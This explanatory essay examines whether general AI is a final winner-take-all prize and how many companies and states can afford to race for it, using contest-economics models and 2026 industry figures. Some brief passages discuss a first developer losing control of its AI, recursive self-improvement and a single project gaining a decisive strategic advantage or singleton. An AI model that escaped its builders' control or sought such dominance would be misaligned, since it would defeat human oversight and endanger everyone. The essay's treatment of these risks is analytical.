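# Is General AI the Last Technological Prize, and How Many Will Race to Build It?

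## What the question is: prizes, contenders and races

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do almost everything a skilled person can do by thinking. Several of the world's largest companies, and a growing number of start-ups, are spending heavily to build it. One influential argument about where this leads starts from the statistician I. J. Good's idea of a "last invention": whoever has such a machine can use it to make every later invention, so no later prize is left for anyone else to win. The rest of the argument runs as follows.

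1. AGI is the last great prize in technology.
2. The prize is very large, and most of it goes to whoever gets there first.
3. Many companies and states will therefore try for it.
4. Their rivalry will bring AGI sooner, and they will take less care in building it.

"Prize" here means the money, power or safety from rivals that a developer expects to gain by reaching AGI or something beyond it. Any step of the argument can fail while the others hold, so it is a mistake to accept or reject the argument whole, as people tend to do.

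Many companies could race to build AGI even if it isn't the last prize. Hundreds of firms built cars in the United States in the early twentieth century, and they didn't need to believe that the car was the final invention. AGI might also be the last invention but earn its makers little. If three companies can each sell an equally capable AGI, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, and most of the benefit goes to their customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild version of this worry already current in the market: if freely downloadable models stay nearly as capable as the best at a fraction of the cost, models become a commodity and the leaders' profit margins shrink. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), works out the limiting case. If every lab published its findings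 immediately, no lab could get ahead of another, and there would be no race however large the prize.

Even if the first to build general AI takes nearly everything, few may try if an attempt costs more than most companies and states can raise. More contenders would not necessarily get there sooner, either. If chips and able researchers are scarce, ten labs with a tenth of the supply each could take longer than one lab with all of it. Nor would a larger or faster race necessarily be less careful. A rule that binds every lab could keep testing thorough even if additional labs brought the date forward, and two contenders at nearly the same stage may take less care than twenty spread out over several years.

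Whether companies join the race also depends on what they believe. They enter because they expect to gain, and they can be wrong. Racing can make them hasty even if the prize does not exist, so doubting the prize does not rule out the danger.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect the argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tests AI systems on them with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. A system with full marks is AGI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that the score measures human-level ability and does not predict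 how much work AI will take over.

OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a still more commercial test, from an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly signed in 2023, under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under this test, AGI is valuable to its developer by definition. The definition based on cognitive tests leaves that question open, since a system could pass every one of them in a market where nobody makes money.

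Some people also doubt that anyone can reach AGI on a particular day. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists in either machines or people. It also reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it was reached. If he is right, being first means much less, because one lab may lead in mathematics in March and another in laboratory work in June without either crossing a line that marks AGI.

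Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. AGI, by contrast, would be able to do the work of a competent chemist, lawyer or engineer. People often conflate the two when they talk about a last prize. An AGI that matches skilled people could speed up invention a great deal, especially if its owner ran a million copies, but the idea that AI would make *every* later invention fits superintelligence better.

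A developer is supposed to get from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which is more capable and so finds the next saving sooner. Gan illustrates this with a scenario that uses specific but invented numbers. It starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Research at the end goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power, and the supply of computing power also grows. At full speed, the whole process takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second.

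Those proportions matter for the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have such an advantage if its AI could disable every other state's weapons and communications before anyone could respond, but a company whose model outsells its competitors' two to one would not. In Gan's scenario, a follower on the same path but three months behind would still be at the halfway mark when the leader finished. Early on, the same three months would have meant a much smaller gap. Whether the late gap is decisive depends on what the leader can do with that lead in three months, given that factories take time to build and rivals have armies.

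A contest is winner-take-all when the first to finish gets the whole prize and the rest get nothing. Patents come close, because two laboratories may find the same drug but only one gets the right to sell it. Most markets favor the first finisher less, and Gan's model allows for this. Each lab's chance of the commercial prize is proportional to exp(−κT), where T is the month in which it finishes and κ sets how strongly the contest rewards an early finish. If κ is zero, each of three labs has a one-third chance, whenever it finishes. As κ grows without limit, the first lab's chance approaches 100 percent, however small its lead. Gan's main case sets κ at about 0.075, which gives a lab that finishes one month before two tied rivals a 35 percent chance, and a lab that finishes a year before them 55 percent. He chose this value so that labs in the model put half their computing power into research,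 so it isn't evidence of how strongly the real contest rewards an early finish. But it does mean that labs in the model can race hard even when the contest is far from winner-take-all.

In an all-pay contest, every entrant pays for its effort but only the winner is rewarded. An open architectural design competition is one example, since the losers have also drawn up plans. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, the contenders are equally able, and each must spend the same sum whether or not it wins. With *n* contenders, each expects to win $1 trillion divided by *n* on average, so entering is worthwhile only if that covers the cost of an attempt. An attempt costing $10 billion leaves room for about 100 contenders, and one costing $200 billion leaves room for five. A huge prize can therefore support many contenders or only a few, depending on the cost of an attempt. Real AI development is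 only partly all-pay, because developers sell their models as they go. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year in August 2026. Income on that scale lets a company stay in the race even if it expects to come second, and also pays for its next attempt.

### Three numbers

"How many are racing?" can mean how many try to build AGI, how many stay near the front, or how many reach it within a year or so of the first. These numbers can differ widely.

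A company or state is a contender if it is spending seriously to reach AGI, whether or not it is near the front. Early in 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, listed eight companies as having said that they intended to build AGI: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even this short list required judgement, since Aguirre included Anthropic while noting that its chief executive dislikes the term and had not explicitly said that he wanted to build AGI. A count by funding is much larger. The venture firm Leonis Capital found 119 new research start-ups that investors had backed since 2024, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), but these include firms that work on robots or on tools for science, and many of them may not intend to build AGI.

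A frontier developer is a contender whose best model is at or close to the best in the world, so who qualifies depends on how models are measured and how close is close enough. One measure of closeness is the lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader could already do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) computed it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He took each model's score on a common index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. A cut-off of two months would exclude both from the frontier, four months would include Moonshot, and six months would include both. The lag also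 depends on when it is measured, since Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out and then grew by a day each day. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag could be larger.

Nobody yet knows how many developers will reach AGI within a year of the first. If lags of three to six months persisted until the first developer got there, both Moonshot and Amazon would be among them. If recursive self-improvement favoured the leader, or if the leader could block the others, the leader might be the only one to reach AGI in that time.

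Different steps of the argument depend on different counts of contenders. Total research spending depends on how many try to build AGI and how much each can spend. The temptation to skimp on safety probably depends more on how many are near the front, since a leader has little to fear from a start-up two years behind. Who holds power afterwards depends on how many build AGI at about the same time. A hundred funded start-ups are therefore not proof that AGI will end up in many hands, since most of them may never build it. Nor does having three companies at the front mean that only three are trying.

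### The field in December 2026

The leading US developers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 tops the index that Raschka used. Meta and xAI are also contenders. In September all five, together with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which by Gan's account commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists as makers of open-weight models. Other contenders are research start-ups, or "neolabs", which are typically founded by scientists from the big labs and put long-term breakthroughs ahead of products. Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI each raised a $2 billion round in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*. The latest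 to report a large round is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly of Google, founded with three colleagues in August 2026. It has 43 people and $1.2 billion, and Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, reports more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work on improving its models and infrastructure. Larger labs also use agents this way. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,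 hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry shares safety standards, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### Four positions

Those who accept the full argument think AGI is the last great prize and will attract many contenders, who will build it sooner and less carefully. Others agree about the prize but think an attempt costs so much that only a few companies and perhaps two states can keep competing. A more sceptical group thinks there is no final prize, because AI is a technology like electricity, whose rewards go over decades to those who use it well. The last group thinks nobody can win the race, because whoever finished first would lose control of what it had built, or would provoke its rivals into sabotage or war before it could benefit from its lead.

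The four disagree first about whether the first developer keeps its lead. The full argument requires a lead that lasts long enough to be worth having, while a lead that rivals erase within months supports those who see no final prize. They also disagree about how many developers there are and will be, which depends on the cost of an attempt. Finally, they disagree about how that number affects the speed and safety of development. This question would remain even if everyone agreed about the prize, since a race between two developers can be as reckless as a race between twenty.

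## The case that general AI is the last great prize and draws many contenders

The idea of a last prize goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by I. J. Good, who had broken German naval codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

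Good's conclusion came with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before this condition, but the idea of a prize depends on it. If the builders could not direct the machine, it might still be humanity's last invention, but nobody would have won anything. Good seems to have changed his mind about the likely outcome. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but by 1998, according to his assistant, he suspected that it would lead to human extinction.

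### A lead that nobody can reverse

Good's reasoning would hold whether one company owned the machine or fifty did, so it gives no builder a reason to hurry ahead of another. Nick Bostrom gave one in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a single project might get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Whether this happens depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the leader's head start over the next project. If the transition takes three weeks and the leader is six months ahead, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes ten years, several projects will be in the transition at once, and a six-month lead matters much less. Bostrom did not rule out a slow transition, but he thought a fast or moderate one likely enough to plan for. The first project to finish could then stop its rivals from following,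 creating what Bostrom called a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group tested this claim against the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945. One reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities. Grace pointed out that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder.

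The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about companies. If a team with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest share of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to lose power to it. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it surprised everyone. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Larger budgets somewhat weaken his argument about output, since a project that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain to produce as much, but they don't affect his argument about seizure.

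### Three meanings of "last"

Calling AGI the last prize can mean that later inventions won't need human inventors, that no later contest can reverse the result, or that no other investment is worth as much.

Good argued for the claim about invention, which is compatible with fierce competition between the owners of such machines. Bostrom's claim was about contests, and it doesn't require a machine that can invent everything. A decisive strategic advantage might end the contest permanently while people were still better than machines at designing drugs. The claim about investment is the most modest of the three, because it only compares AGI with other uses of the same money today. It could be true in 2026 and false in 2040 if a better investment appeared.

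A company's board can justify entering with the claim about investment alone, but the urgency is harder to justify. If later contests can reverse the result, a company that arrives a year late loses a year's profits but can still win later.

### Profit, power and fear

Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a company with general AI could sell into every sector at once, while a drug company or carmaker sells into one. He thinks the greater attraction, which most companies avoid discussing in public, is that general AI could replace workers one for one, whereas less capable AI only makes them more productive. An employer reluctant to pay thousands of dollars a year for a software tool will readily pay that much if it saves a salary.

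Labour costs make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. If wages are half of that economy, AI takes over a tenth of the paid work, and its makers charge half of what the workers earned, the makers would together collect $2.5 trillion a year. This estimate doesn't show how much any one maker could keep, which is the question critics of the whole idea focus on.

States also have a military motive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that the resulting lead would be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years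 ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used. In a very rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

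The comparison supports the longer leads better than the shorter ones. The coalition had spent decades manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them, whereas a country that had just acquired superintelligence would have only designs at first. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap, but factories take time to build. His case for a lead of months therefore depends on weapons that need little manufacturing, especially hacking.

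A state can also want AGI for economic reasons, even if it doesn't expect to win a war with it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI came to do most work, the amount of AI a country could run would largely determine its economic power, much as its labour force does now.

Contenders also race because they fear a worse winner, usually arguing that "if we don't, someone else will". Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator whose robot police obey every order and whose lie detectors expose every dissenter, and he fears that this dictatorship, unlike past ones, would never end. Aguirre, who wants the race stopped, sees the same reasoning in every contender. In his account, companies see themselves as responsible stewards of AGI's power, states see themselves as guardians against a hostile rival, and each trusts itself with that power more than it trusts the others.

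Fear can bring in people who expect no profit and would prefer that nobody built AGI. When founders start a lab because they distrust the existing ones, anyone who distrusts the new founders has a reason to start another. But fear is a good reason to enter only if entering makes the outcome they fear less likely.

### What companies say about the prize

Companies say more about their aim of building AGI than about what it would be worth. In the statements that Aguirre collected up to early 2025, OpenAI's original mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which it could in principle have achieved by helping another developer. In more recent documents, the mission is to "build" safe and beneficial AGI. Elon Musk said that xAI's overarching goal was "to build a good AGI", which suggests that he expected others to build a bad one. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that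 better models and more computing power would "propel us closer to achieving AGI". DeepSeek, which publishes much of its work, wrote of "shared AGI goals", which does not suggest a contest with one winner. None of these statements includes an estimate of AGI's value, and all of them also serve to attract staff and investors. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that American labs think they are about to develop superintelligence, which could give an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it.

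The plainest figure comes from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 before its sale of shares to the public, says the company has identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", worth $28.5 trillion excluding China and Russia. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of this, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", or AI for businesses and other organisations. The rest is $1.6 trillion for satellite connections and $370 billion for rockets and other space business.

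Business software alone can't explain a number of that size. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Alvin Wang Graylin (2026) notes that the world market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, and infers that the rest must be the wages of white-collar workers whom AI would replace. Those wages total about $30 trillion a year worldwide. According to Graylin, many heads of AI labs and their investors privately make the same assumption, though he thinks they are wrong about who would get the money. In the filing, SpaceX describes AI as an amplifier of human minds and denies that it is a substitute for them. But it also describes Macrohard, a platform meant to "create a fully AI-operated software company", and it is hard to see what besides pay could supply most of the $22.7 trillion.

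The figure is poor evidence of what SpaceX expects to win. An addressable market is the maximum revenue available, as Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) explains. It isn't a forecast of sales or profit, and a company selling shares has an incentive to choose a large figure. In the filing, SpaceX warns investors not to rely unduly on its market estimates. Its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, about one eight-thousandth of the AI market it claims, and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

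SpaceX's spending and contracts are more informative. In the first three months of 2026, its capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion, more than three times what it spent on rockets and satellite connections together. In May it agreed to rent about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic, one of its main rivals, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A company certain that the first to reach AGI would take everything would be unlikely to rent chips to a competitor that might get there first. SpaceX can end the deal at 90 days' notice after the first three months, so it may just be keeping its options open. But it evidently thinks companies can make good money from the race without winning it.

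### What a small chance is worth

Even a small chance of winning can justify enormous spending. A contender with a 2 percent chance at a prize worth $10 trillion has expected winnings of $200 billion, so on average it gains by entering if the attempt costs less than that. A $10 trillion prize is reasonable to someone who believes SpaceX's estimate. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a profit of $500 billion a year forever is worth $10 trillion, and that profit is less than 2 percent of the yearly AI revenue that SpaceX thinks is available.

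The calculation so far assumes that only first place pays. If the contender also has a 10 percent chance of coming second, and second place is worth $1 trillion because customers want an alternative supplier, its expected winnings rise by $100 billion. The most it should pay then rises to $300 billion.

Staying out can be costly too. Imagine that the contender already owns a search engine worth $1 trillion. If it stays out of the race, it has a 50 percent chance of losing that business to somebody else's AI. If it enters, the chance is 35 percent. Entering therefore saves it $150 billion on average and raises the limit to $450 billion. Only the difference between the two chances counts, since a loss that would happen anyway is no reason to enter. In general, the limit is

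*pV* + *qS* + (*L*<sub>out</sub> − *L*<sub>in</sub>),

where *p* and *q* are the chances of coming first and second, *V* and *S* are what those places are worth, and the two *L*s are the expected losses from staying out and from going in.

Of the $450 billion, the owner of the search engine should now be willing to pay up to $250 billion even if first place were worth nothing. Large technology companies may therefore join the race mainly to protect what they have, whatever they believe about a last invention. States may likewise join for fear of a worse winner. A state that would pay $50 trillion to avoid a hostile power's victory, and can reduce the chance of it from 30 percent to 29, should be willing to spend up to $500 billion to do so.

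These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. If the $10 trillion prize arrives in ten years and investors want a return of 10 percent a year, it is worth about $3.9 trillion today, and a 2 percent chance of it is worth about $77 billion. That $77 billion is also an average, and there is a 98 percent chance of getting nothing. An investor with stakes in thirty companies can tolerate that risk more easily than a company that has bet everything on one attempt.

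The contenders' chances of coming first also can't total more than 100 percent, so at most fifty can each have a 2 percent chance. If a hundred believe they do, they overestimate their chances twofold on average, and together they would be willing to pay $20 trillion for a $10 trillion prize. Such optimism would draw in more contenders than the prize justifies.

### Wanting to enter and being able to

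The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that those who want the prize will compete for it. Many countries would have gained prestige by landing people on the Moon in the 1960s, but only two made a serious attempt. The calculation above also takes the 2 percent chance for granted, but a contender needs chips, electricity and researchers to have that chance. A start-up with $50 million cannot afford enough of them to have a 2 percent chance at the $10 trillion.

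SpaceX tells investors that its market is the largest in history and that few companies can compete for it. According to its filing, only operators with access to huge amounts of power, very large clusters of chips and closely integrated training systems can train leading models, and their advantages compound over time. SpaceX owns such clusters and gains if investors believe this, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the hope of many contenders.

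A contender can compete without owning its chips. Anthropic, one of the leaders, rents chips from SpaceX. Cursor, which makes programming tools and has trained its own model, obtained the use of SpaceX chips in April 2026 in return for data, software and help from some of its staff. Under a related agreement, SpaceX gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. A company that relies on another's chips therefore risks losing them or being bought by its supplier.

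States might steal part of what they need. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could become competitive by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and stealing algorithms or trained models from poorly guarded American labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* also describes those labs as vulnerable to espionage. A state that stole a model would avoid the cost of training it but would still need a great many chips to run it.

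A large prize helps contenders raise the money to pursue it, because investors will pay for a share of even a small chance of winning. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, a start-up needs only a one-in-ten-thousand chance to justify an investment of $1 billion. This helps to explain why research start-ups with a few dozen staff can raise such sums, and why there may be many more of them. But $1 billion isn't enough to put them among the leaders. In early 2026, it would have covered SpaceX's capital spending on AI for less than two weeks.

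## The case that so costly a prize leaves only a few contenders

Those who expect only a few contenders for general AI accept that the prize is enormous, but think the cost of competing tends to rise with the size of the prize.

Contenders choose how much to spend, and each can improve its chances by outspending the others. As a result, far fewer can expect to break even than if every attempt cost the same fixed sum, in which case the number of contenders would be the value of the prize divided by that sum.

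### How rivalry shrinks the field

Economists often treat such a contest as a lottery in which every dollar buys a ticket. A contender that spends *x*, when all contenders together spend *X*, wins with probability *x*/*X*. If the prize is worth *V*, its expected profit is *Vx*/*X* − *x*. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it goes on spending until *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² equals 1. With *n* equal contenders, *X* is *nx*, and each spends

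*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Each contender expects to win *V*/*n* on average, which leaves *V*/*n*² after its spending. Two contenders for a $10 trillion prize would each spend $2.5 trillion and expect a profit of $2.5 trillion. Ten would each spend $900 billion and expect a profit of only $100 billion.

Suppose everyone must also pay an entry cost *F* before having any chance at all, for a first large cluster of chips and a team that can use it. Entry pays as long as *V*/*n*² is at least *F*, so it stops near

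*n* = √(*V*/*F*).

If *V* is $10 trillion and *F* is $100 billion, ten contenders enter. Together they spend $9 trillion on the contest, 90 percent of the prize, and another $1 trillion on entry costs, so on average they break even, though one of them may make a fortune.

Because the number of contenders depends on the square root of the prize, even large errors in estimating the prize change that number only moderately. With the same entry cost, a $1 trillion prize attracts three contenders and a $100 trillion prize attracts 31. Only the ratio of *V* to *F* matters, so multiplying both by four still leaves ten contenders. A growing prize therefore attracts more contenders only if it grows faster than the cost of entry.

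The formula assumes that contenders can raise as much as they want to spend. If investors will give each one at most $300 billion beyond the entry cost, an attempt costs $400 billion and the same prize can support 25 contenders. Limited funding can therefore increase the number of contenders, provided that 25 companies can each raise $400 billion.

The argument for few contenders also depends on companies entering only for the prize. A company that would protect $50 billion of existing business by entering needs only $50 billion from the contest, which would have room for 14 such companies.

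Finally, it assumes that contenders are equally good. When five equal contenders are already competing, they spend a total of 80 percent of the prize's value, so a newcomer's first dollar buys about $1.25 of expected winnings. A newcomer that needs $1.30 to do what the others do for $1 will stay out even if entry is free. Against ten contenders, a newcomer will stay out if its costs are more than about 11 percent higher than theirs.

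### A model that leaves one contender

Inequality matters far more in a model by the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, give each team a chance of winning equal to

*ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*),

where *x* is the team's own research effort and *y* is its rival's. The number *a* is the best chance the team could ever have with its knowledge and technology. The number *b* stands for the difficulty of the research, which keeps the team's chance below *a* even if nobody else competes. The two teams' chances can add up to less than 100 percent, since both may fail.

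Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. If the prize is worth 1 and a unit of research costs *c*, a team breaks even when the two teams' combined research reaches *a*/*c* − *b*, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. A team does just enough research to bring the combined amount up to that total, and stays out if its rival's research already reaches it.

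Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 1 for both teams, but *a* is 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.5 for the weaker. Their coefficients are then 0.5 and 0.4. The stronger team spends half the value of the prize. The weaker team does no research, because it would lose money on any research beyond a total of 0.4, so a small difference in ability is enough to keep it out of the race.

Strictly applied, the model leaves only one contender unless several teams tie exactly for first place. Naudé and Dimitri conclude more loosely that "only the most competitive teams will participate", and estimate that there are about half a dozen serious contenders. They based that estimate on their impression of the field in 2018, when Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Of the three, only Google is among the leading American developers today, so patents were a poor guide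 to who would compete.

The result is so extreme because the stronger team spends everything it expects to win. If it wanted profit, it would stop earlier. In the example, it would spend about 14 percent of the prize if it were alone, which leaves room for the weaker team. If the weaker team still cares only about winning, it ends up spending 32 percent to the stronger team's 8 percent and is about three times as likely to win.

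Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize for AI that is advanced but falls short of AGI. It makes research more rewarding, so the team that enters spends more and is more likely to reach AGI. The team with the highest coefficient is still the only one to enter, although the extra prize may change which team that is. The paper contradicts itself on the number of contenders. It recommends public second prizes partly to reduce the number of teams, but concludes that a second prize attracts more of them. Neither claim follows from the model. In the real market, sales of today's AI also support companies that expect to come second, so the model probably overstates how easily runners-up are driven out.

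They fear that a hurried winner would build an "unfriendly" AGI, one that harms people, so they propose taxing the winner at a rate of 1 − *f*, where *f* is the government's rating of the AGI's friendliness on a scale from 0 to 1. A tax at rate *t* lowers each team's coefficient to (1 − *t*)*a*/*c* − *b*, and in the example the stronger team gives up altogether at a rate of 83 percent. They would combine the tax with public procurement, in which governments order a friendly AGI, write safety constraints into the contract and coordinate the search for it. They accept that this combination would come close to nationalisation.

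The tax works only if the government can measure friendliness and can still collect the money. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. A tax in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to race. And two of the proposals conflict, since a second prize increases spending on the race and the tax reduces it.

### Costs that grow with the prize

Both models take the cost as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why it may rise with the size of the market. A cost is sunk if a company can't get the money back when it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the cost of building the smallest factory that works properly. Sutton called others endogenous because companies choose them to outdo each other.

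Salt and soft drinks show the difference. A salt company needs a plant of a certain size, and customers don't much care whose salt they buy. If the market becomes four times as large, the number of salt companies doubles in a standard model, following the same square-root rule as in the lottery. A soft-drinks company can win customers by advertising. When its market becomes four times as large, a successful campaign earns more, so companies spend more on advertising and newcomers have to match them. Spending per company can then grow as fast as the market, so the number of companies levels off however large the market gets.

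Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and other economists have tested his theory elsewhere. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, confirmed most of his predictions for advertising and research spending. The least concentrated markets where companies could choose their sunk costs were more concentrated than the least concentrated markets where technology fixed those costs, and growth reduced their concentration less. Marín and Siotis, in *Innovation and Market Structure*, also found strong support for the theory in the chemical industry, where research spending takes the place of advertising.

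Sutton's theory should apply to AI if more spending reliably buys a better model and customers care about the difference. The entry cost then depends partly on how much the leaders choose to spend. If staying in the race always costs 1 percent of the prize, the formula gives ten contenders, whether the prize is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If it costs 4 percent, the formula gives five. But the theory sets only a minimum for concentration, so we can't use it to predict whether there will be three developers or twelve.

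### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several can. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology-policy researcher Jai Vipra asked whether AI is becoming one. They studied foundation models, the large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses.

Training such a model is expensive, but each additional answer costs little, so doubling a developer's customers halves its training cost per customer. The same model can also check computer code and plan holidays, which gives its owner an advantage over more specialised rivals. Training costs were also rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. Researchers had found "scaling laws" that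 predict how much a model improves with more computing power, which made it less risky to spend more. As costs rise, a market of a given size supports fewer developers.

Korinek and Vipra also describe ways a lead might reinforce itself. Users tend to stay with a service they know, and their conversations supply some training data. Researchers want to work with the most computing power and alongside other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. Most importantly, recursive self-improvement could end in a monopoly if further progress doesn't become too difficult.

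They give nearly as many reasons to doubt that only a few contenders will remain. The market is growing along with the cost, and they don't know whether the market (*V* in the entry formula) or the cost (*F*) will grow faster. Network effects are weak, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Data from users isn't the main source of improvement, and if each extra batch helps less than the last, this data can even favour the company that is behind.

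Their picture of the market also changed within about a year. In September 2023 they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's latest model was expected to win only 55 percent of its comparisons with Google's, which ranked second, and 58 percent against Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

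Such close competition can drive companies out. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models. At those prices, no developer could recover what it had spent on training. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies competed at a loss until most of them failed. The few survivors then made the monopoly profits that had attracted so many entrants.

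The market has since grown much faster than they could have foreseen. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately in the chart. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion. The market has grown fast enough to keep up with the cost for at least two companies.

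### The cost of staying at the front in 2026

The price of a training run greatly understates the cost of competing. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Such estimates usually count only the final run, leaving out earlier trial runs, staff, and the data centers that serve customers.

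OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and lost about $38.5 billion, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that its revenue was $13 billion. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026) reports in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* that about $19 billion of the spending went on research and development. Most of the loss was an accounting charge of about $30 billion, which arose because investors' claims on the company had become more valuable. Excluding this charge and other non-cash items, such as shares for staff, OpenAI lost $8 billion.

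The $100 billion entry cost in the lottery example is about three years of OpenAI's spending at the 2025 rate. A newcomer can't count on matching OpenAI's revenue from customers, but if it did, its net cost would be about $63 billion over three years, and a $10 trillion prize could support 12 contenders.

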